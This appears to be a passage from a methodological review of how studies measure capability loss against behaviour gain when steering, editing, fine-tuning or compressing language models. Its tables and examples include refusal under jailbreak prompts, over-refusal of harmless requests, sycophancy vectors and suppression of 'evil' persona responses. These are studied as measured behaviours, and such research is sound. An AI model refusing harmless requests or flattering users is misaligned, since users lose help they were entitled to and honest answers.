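The curves cross between 20 and 30 verdicts. The adapter has the lower average loss (3.4 points compared with 4.0), but a developer who needs only 15 more frank verdicts should choose steering. Studies should therefore report matched losses at several gains.

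A curve can also reach the same gain at two strengths, in which case comparisons should use the strength with the smaller loss. The poetry chatbot gains 42 verdicts at strength 4 and loses 12 points on the quiz, but it gains the same number somewhere between strengths 2 and 3 and loses only 2.5 points.

Sometimes one method never reaches the gain that another produces. *Steer2Edit* turns a steering vector into small weight changes in selected parts of the network. The paper tested one edited model and steering at four strengths to make Llama-2-70B refuse harmful requests more often when jailbreak attacks disguise them. It measured utility as average accuracy on common sense, mathematics and programming questions.

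| Setting | Harmful requests refused (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Steering, 0.5 | 74.3 | 50.4 |
| Steering, 1.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| Steering, 1.5 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Steering, 2.0 | 57.7 | 23.0 |
| Edited model | 97.0 | 35.7 |

No steering setting reaches the edited model's 97% refusal rate, so the two methods' losses can't be compared at that gain. Comparing settings with similar losses works better. Steering at a strength of 1.5 loses 14 points of utility and gains 13 points of refusal, while the edited model loses 16 and gains 30. If the loss of utility is limited to 5 points, steering at 1.0 is the best setting in the table, but a fair comparison would need a weaker edit. Extending the steering curve beyond its last point would be a mistake because refusals were already falling at a strength of 2.0.

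A model can refuse more harmful requests by refusing more of everything, so *Steer2Edit* also compares methods at similar rates of over-refusal, the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that a model declines. On Llama-2-7B, the edited model refused 88.1% of harmful requests with an over-refusal rate of 66.4%, while the steered model refused 60.5% with a nearly equal over-refusal rate of 65.8%. Matching on over-refusal doesn't account for lost ability, and the edited model's average accuracy on the three ability tests also fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

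In *Steer2Edit*'s fine-tuning tests, training all the weights on examples of refusal increased refusals but often reduced utility sharply. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, barely changed either. Its curve stays too close to the original model to compare with the others at any useful gain. The paper attributes this to the adapter's limited capacity, though longer training might have helped. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, LoRA expressed the target concepts about as strongly as steering vectors did.

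### Dividing the loss by the gain

A ratio of loss to gain seems to reduce the comparison to one number, but it breaks down when the gain is small. *Steer2Edit* adapted AlphaEdit, which was designed for editing facts, to change behaviour instead. It had almost no effect:

| Method and target | Gain | Utility lost | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, refusal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
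| AlphaEdit, truthfulness | −0.4 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| *Steer2Edit*, refusal | 38.3 | 7.5 | 0.20 |
| *Steer2Edit*, truthfulness | 12.8 | 3.1 | 0.24 |

AlphaEdit has the same ratio in both rows, although behaviour improved slightly and utility fell in one, and the reverse happened in the other. Changes this small could easily be noise. If the true gain in refusal were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the ratio would be 5.

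Ratios also make weak settings look better when a curve bends upward. The poetry chatbot lost 0.13 arithmetic points per frank verdict at strength 1, 0.26 at strength 2 and 0.40 at strength 3. A method tested at strength 1 would therefore look better than one tested at strength 3, even if their curves were identical.

*Don't Lose Focus* avoids part of this problem by testing the two components of a steering vector separately, in the attention heads where steering disturbed attention most. Steering with the component that SKOP keeps gained 7.4 points on TruthfulQA and lost 6.0 on common sense and mathematics. Steering with the component it removes gained only 1.7 and lost 18.4, but that ratio of almost 11 rests on a very small gain. When the researchers scaled the removed component up to the length of the kept one, it gained 6.2 points and lost 44.7. The gains were then roughly equal, so the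 difference in losses is much firmer evidence that the removed component causes the damage.

### A loss as the gap to a smaller model

Another way to express a loss is to name a smaller model that scores about the same. A reader did this online when disputing a result in a paper from Anthropic. *Persona vectors* reported that preventative steering caused little or no loss of capability on MMLU. The reader objected that at a coefficient of 1.0, the score for "evil" responses fell from about 90% to 50%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from about 58% to 50%. The reader compared the lower accuracy to that of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

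Anthropic's announcement plots preventative steering and ordinary steering after training in separate panels, and says that ordinary steering can lower MMLU accuracy. An 8-point fall in accuracy contradicts the claim about preventative steering only if it appears in that method's panel. The later experiments with new facts support the claim for MMLU, but they don't show what happened in the disputed case because they used different training data.

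Whether a result counts as a gain or a loss also depends on the baseline. In the same discussion, the researchers described a preliminary test with correct medical advice as the training data. The original model scored 72.4% on MMLU, the fine-tuned model 68.8%, and the model fine-tuned with preventative steering 72.3%. The result for preventative steering is therefore a loss of 0.1 points relative to the original model, or a gain of 3.5 points relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

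An 8-point fall from 58% is also a loss of 14% of the score, 24% of the margin above random guessing, or 0.32 in log-odds. The comparison with a smaller model is easier to grasp, and it raises the question of why a developer would steer the large model if one that is much cheaper to run could reach the same accuracy.

Comparing a steered model with a smaller one is fair only if both are tested with the same questions, prompts and scoring. Scores published in different studies can differ too much to compare. Before any steering, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46% on MMLU in one steering study and 70% in another. Sprejer and colleagues' results allow a fair comparison because they tested two sizes of Llama on the same questions. Without steering, the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 85% and the 8-billion-parameter model about 64%. Steering reduced the larger model's score to 73%, more than half of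 the way down to the smaller model's score.

Even then, the comparison holds only for MMLU. A steered 70-billion-parameter model might be better than the smaller model at writing code and worse at arithmetic.

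## How an insensitive metric distorts the trade-off

Matching methods and converting units help only if the metric on the capability axis detects the loss. If it doesn't, the curve is flat because the capability score stays the same as the behaviour changes, and readers may wrongly conclude that the intervention doesn't reduce capability.

That conclusion has three premises: that the capability score would have fallen if the model had lost ability, that the behaviour score moved because the behaviour changed, and that the researchers did not use the data they report to choose the setting.

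### A flat stretch in a measured curve

Li and colleagues' steering lowered BBQ scores partly by making models answer less often. They also measured its effect on MMLU accuracy and on perplexity on Wikipedia text. On Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy was flat up to strength 2, although perplexity had already risen by 30%. At strength 8, MMLU accuracy had fallen from 54.5% to 31.8%, and perplexity had risen from 11.6 to 57.4. A study that measured only MMLU and stopped at strength 2 would have found no loss of capability.

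A separate run on the same model compared the usual contrastive direction with one built from the gradients of the answer options:

| Strength | MMLU, contrastive (%) | Perplexity, contrastive | MMLU, gradient (%) | Perplexity, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | 11.59 | 54.5 | 11.59 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 14.55 | 53.8 | 11.91 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 22.63 | 53.8 | 12.26 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 101.30 | 53.8 | 12.84 |

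The MMLU test had only 400 questions, so each was worth a quarter of a percentage point. At strength 4, where perplexity had nearly doubled, the model answered eight fewer questions correctly with the contrastive direction applied. A test of 400 questions is usually too small to detect a drop of that size. The questions also came from only five of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Perplexity could have overstated the damage, since it also rises when a model only becomes less confident in its predictions. But accuracy also fell on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer, by 0.8 points at strength 2 and 2.9 points at strength 4. Some of those errors were probably wrong choices of "can't be determined", which still count as failures. The model therefore probably lost some capability where its MMLU score stayed flat, though the loss at strength 2 looks small on every measure except perplexity.

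Mistral-7B's scores barely changed on either axis. At strength 8, its MMLU accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3% and its perplexity from 14.0 to 14.1. Two flat axes are better evidence of preserved capability than one, but the direction may have had little effect on this model. Its MMLU accuracy also had little room to fall, because guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%.

MMLU is sensitive in some cases. It fell by 16 points in one of the honesty experiments of Herbster and colleagues, and it reacted more than their two judge-based tests did. An axis's sensitivity depends on the intervention, the model and the number of questions, so each study has to show it for its own case.

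### A behaviour score that moves for another reason

A flat capability curve means little if the behaviour didn't change as intended. One check is to compare the intervention with random directions of the same size. In Li and colleagues' tests on the Age category of BBQ, the steering direction lowered the share of stereotyped answers by 3.0 points, while random directions raised it by 0.2 points on average. On Religion, the direction built for that category did no better than random ones (*p* = 0.20). They write that without the comparison, they would have reported an effect that did not exist.

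Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) found a different problem in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, where they steered 13 models on a summarization task. Toxicity scores hardly rose until the steering was strong enough to ruin the text, and then the models often repeated toxic words in a loop. The classifiers rated this output as toxic, even though it was no longer really a summary.

Sentiment was easier to steer. On Llama 8B, strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 shifted the sentiment of the summaries but left them about as close to the reference summaries as without steering. At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, models began to invent facts that suited the requested sentiment. Part of the sentiment score then came from describing a happier or sadder event than the one in the article.

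A real change in behaviour can also be narrower than its score suggests. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested each on the other topic. In the nine conditions with a clear gain on the original topic, the median gain on the other topic was only 46.5% as large. A curve drawn on political questions would overstate the gain for users who ask about other topics.

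### A setting that got lucky

Suppose a researcher tests 20 settings on 1,500 questions, each setting with a true loss of 2 points. If a fifth of the answers change, the standard error is about 1.2 points. With independent errors, the highest-scoring setting would score about 2.2 points too high and appear to gain 0.2 points. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring strengths tend to share their errors. Still, a researcher who reports the best setting's score on the same questions used to select it will tend to understate the loss.

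In Raj's study, the average behavioural gain hardly shrank on new questions, from 0.125 to 0.124. The capability results were less stable, and even under the three-point budget, only 44 of the 55 chosen settings stayed within the limit on new questions. One likely reason is that settings chosen under a capability budget are close to the limit, where small chance differences in score determine which ones pass.

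Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on their full set of English test prompts before testing how well the effects carried over to other languages. They acknowledge that this may have made the chosen strengths look somewhat better than they are. The risk is modest, because they chose only once per method and averaged over hundreds of concepts. Their cost curves also cover a range of strengths, not just the chosen one, up to the strength that expressed the concept most strongly.

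Researchers can also select the test instead of the setting. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), studies usually check side effects on a few hand-picked metrics. If a researcher tries several benchmarks and plots the flattest one, testing on new questions from that benchmark will not reveal the problem.

### Broad damage against narrow damage

An insensitive axis can also make the wrong method look better. Suppose a model has 100 equally important abilities, each at 80% accuracy. Intervention A lowers accuracy on every ability by 0.5 percentage points and raises the loss on every token by 0.05 nats. Intervention B lowers accuracy on one ability to 25%, which is chance level, and raises the loss by 3 nats on 1% of tokens.

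For B, the average accuracy falls by 55/100, or 0.55 points. Its average loss per token rises by 0.03 nats, which multiplies perplexity by *e*^0.03. The results are:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in average accuracy (points) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Rise in perplexity | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Root mean square of the losses (points) | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Fall in the worst ability (points) | 0.5 | 55 |

Average accuracy barely separates the two. Even if the lost answers were the only ones that changed, a study would need more than 300,000 questions to reliably detect a 0.05-point difference. Perplexity does separate them, but B scores better even though it has wiped out an ability.

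The error carries over to the reported trade-off. Suppose both interventions gain 40 frank verdicts at full strength, and the developer accepts a perplexity rise of 3%. B stays just within that limit at full strength. A has to be reduced to 60% strength, and if its effects are proportional to strength, it gains only 24 verdicts. In the study's results, B would appear to change behaviour far more than A for the same rise in perplexity.

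Narrow damage does not always produce the lower perplexity. If B had added 6 nats instead of 3 to the loss on each of those tokens, perplexity would have risen by 6.2% and A would have looked better. Which intervention looks better depends on how badly the model now predicts the affected tokens and how common they are in the test text. B may be the right choice for a developer who never needs the lost ability, but that developer would have to know which ability it is.

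### Which interventions do narrow damage

An insensitive metric can therefore favour whichever method does narrow damage. There is evidence of such damage in all three families. Computed edits do much of their damage on prompts that mention the edited subject, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found with ROME. After fine-tuning, one of Abro and Tahir's models lost nearly all its accuracy on math word problems but improved on four of nine benchmarks. In Siu and colleagues' steering experiments, reasoning scores barely changed while social behaviours changed a lot.

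This evidence doesn't establish which family of interventions does the narrowest damage. Establishing that would require comparing steering vectors, edits and fine-tuned models at equal strength and testing each ability separately. Yang and colleagues come closest, with LoRA and full fine-tuning among their 23 methods, but they tested no fact edits, and their main curves average the side effects. Within fine-tuning, Thede and colleagues found that training on example answers caused the most drift, while training on preferences between answers caused less and sometimes restored lost abilities. Their result compares the amount of damage but doesn't show how concentrated it was.

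There is better evidence that damage can be narrow because a method protects the kind of text its designers gave it. GPTQ, one of the compression methods that Ye and colleagues tested, chooses its rounding to preserve the network's computations on a sample of text, here Wikipedia. It did better than plain rounding on Wikipedia perplexity and financial classification, but slightly worse on numerical questions. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia sample with the same amount of text from financial tasks, GPTQ regained 3.0 of the 5.5 points it had lost on those questions. Editing and steering methods that protect a sample of ordinary text or prompts may likewise shift damage to whatever the sample leaves out.

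Even random damage is less uniform than intervention A. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, deleted layers and common compression methods. The models first lost the tasks on which the right answer had only a small lead over the alternatives. Within a task, they first lost the facts with rare answers. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) found a similar pattern when they rounded the activations of four models to four bits. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three could recall as one that all three could. A benchmark of well-known facts would therefore understate the loss from most kinds of damage.

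### Distorted shapes and reversed rankings

Some distortions change how steep a curve looks without changing which method is better. For example, guessing on a four-option test shrinks the measured loss of knowledge by a quarter for every method.

Thresholds can create a false cliff. Suppose the right answer leads the best wrong one by between 1.5 and 2.5 logits, spread evenly over the questions, and every step in strength reduces all the leads by 0.5:

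| Strength | Average lead (logits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0% |

The model gets worse at a constant rate, but the accuracy curve shows a safe region followed by a sudden collapse. The collapse is real for someone who only needs the top answer to these questions, but the safe region is misleading, because questions with leads one logit smaller would have shown a 50-point accuracy loss at strength 2. Li and colleagues' MMLU results have the same general shape.

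Severity labels also add thresholds. Thede and colleagues call a relative loss of 1 to 5% minor and one of 5 to 10% moderate, so losses of 4.9% and 5.1% get different labels. They avoid this problem in their analysis by using the continuous values and keeping the labels only for display.

Distortions like these cannot reverse a ranking as long as a larger real loss never produces a smaller measured loss. They can produce ties, as accuracy does below strength 4 in the example, and sampling error then determines which method seems better. They also affect any conclusion drawn from a curve's slope or the point where it bends.

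A ranking can reverse when methods damage different abilities and the test gives those abilities the wrong weights, as with A and B. How often this happens depends on how similar the damage is. Wang and Bagci modelled the share of a task's above-chance score that survives as

share left = exp(−*nh*)

where *h* is the amount of damage and *n* is the fragility of the task. If this held exactly, with the same fragilities for every method, damage would work like a single dial. Any one task would then rank the methods correctly, although a fragile task would give a steep curve and a robust one a nearly flat curve. One set of fragilities per model explained 72–82% of the variation across all seven kinds of damage, and a separate set for each kind explained 84–91%. For these methods, the single dial is a fair approximation.

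In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results, perplexity also made losses look small. It correctly ordered 33 of 34 pairs of settings by how much accuracy they lost on factual questions, but it rose by only 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23% in relative terms. They warn that the order is reliable only while the rounding error behaves like random noise. Two compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B differed by just 0.05 nats in loss per token, yet one scored 11 points lower on TriviaQA. In that version, rounding had turned most of the small activation values into zeros, which deletes information systematically.

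Steering, editing and fine-tuning probably act less like a single dial than compression does, because they have specific targets. The formula also doesn't account for the gains that fine-tuning often brings alongside its losses. Rankings from one test are therefore less reliable for these interventions than for compression. Li and colleagues' two runs may be an example. At strength 8, the contrastive direction in the first run had the lower perplexity (57.4 against 101.3) but also the lower MMLU score (31.8% against 42.5%). They caution against comparing the runs directly because the setups differed, but both runs started from the same scores.

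*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) offers a reason why perplexity and accuracy don't always change together. If compression lowers the likelihood of all the answer options equally, perplexity worsens, but the options stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Across compressed models, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

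### Checking an axis on known damage

The most direct way to check whether a capability test would detect damage is to damage the model deliberately. A researcher can apply a known kind of damage in increasing doses, run the cost curve's capability test at each dose, and record the smallest dose that the test detects.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduced TinyChange, a benchmark for testing how small a change to a company's model a customer could detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, adding noise or deleting weights, in doses that mostly rise in powers of two. A test with 100 MMLU algebra questions reliably detected deletion once a sixteenth of the weights were gone. Tracking the log-probabilities of a single token detected it at 1/1,024, the smallest dose tested. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*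 (2026) extended the benchmark to nine models and to doses as small as a millionth of the weights.

These figures overstate how sensitive MMLU would be as a capability axis, because Chauvin and colleagues compared accuracy question by question, so gains could not cancel losses as they can in an overall score. Their tests also detect that a model has changed without showing whether it got worse. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method they tried, so a flat score is weak evidence that an adapter did no harm.

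Known damage also shows that multiple choice is the least sensitive of four test formats that Wang and Bagci compared using the same answers. The other three were writing the answer, putting it in JSON, and writing it twice in a template. Their median fragility under random damage was 1.5, 2.5 and 8 times that of multiple choice, respectively. By Wang and Bagci's formula, damage that leaves 95% of the multiple-choice score would leave about 93%, 88% and 66% of the scores on the other formats. Most of the extra losses with JSON and the template were formatting errors, and many of those responses still contained the right answer. But written answers were still more fragile than multiple choice when the scoring ignored format.

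Damage spread over the whole model can't show whether an axis detects a narrow loss, so the planted damage has to be narrow too. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) presents a method for finding parameters that matter for mathematics but not for other tasks. Deleting them nearly eliminated performance on competition mathematics and left scores on MMLU and RACE, a reading test, largely unchanged. The method used MMLU or RACE as its example of a non-mathematical task, which accounts for some of that stability. Still, it produces a model that has lost one ability, which a researcher can use to test a capability axis. Deleting whole layers is cruder but can also work. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing certain layers severely damaged performance on math word problems and coding, while summarization held up fairly well.

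Perplexity has failed a check of this kind. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) reports that perplexity didn't change significantly in three Vicuna models until compression reached 45–60%, although the models' abilities had already begun to change. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, perplexity was the first measure to change. Checking an axis against one kind of damage therefore doesn't show whether it is sensitive to another.

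It often takes less work to damage a model's answers than to damage the model. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) added an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of a model's programs, which stops them from running, and had a judge model score the results. The score never moved by more than 0.24 points, while the share of programs with valid syntax fell to between 89% and 40%. One reason is that a problem counted as solved if the judge approved any of 32 attempts. If the judge has a 50% chance of approving each attempt, a problem fails less than once in four billion times, and at 20% it still fails less than once in a thousand. The judge also approved many invalid programs. In a real incident in the same study, it accepted 61% of the unparseable Python programs that one faulty model produced.

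A good check also includes harmless changes, since an axis that reacts to every change isn't useful either. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) tests evaluation metrics on texts altered at five levels of severity. The lowest level is a paraphrase that keeps all the information, and the highest replaces the subject or object so that the statement is wrong. A sound metric should take almost nothing off the score for the paraphrase and give lower scores as the severity increases.

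These checks come from research on compression, code evaluation, text metrics and the monitoring of commercial models. Steering studies such as Raj's and Li and colleagues' include random directions, which mainly test the behaviour axis. A researcher could easily adapt these checks to steering by taking the original model's saved benchmark answers, replacing correct arithmetic answers with wrong ones, and recomputing the overall score to see how much arithmetic the model could lose before the drop exceeded the budget.

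Without such a check, a flat score supports only a modest claim. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared ways to limit misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning and found that scores on most of its eight benchmarks stayed in a narrow band. It concluded only that catastrophic losses of ability were not an obvious explanation for its results. Testing the benchmarks on deliberately damaged models would have let the paper state how large a loss it could rule out.
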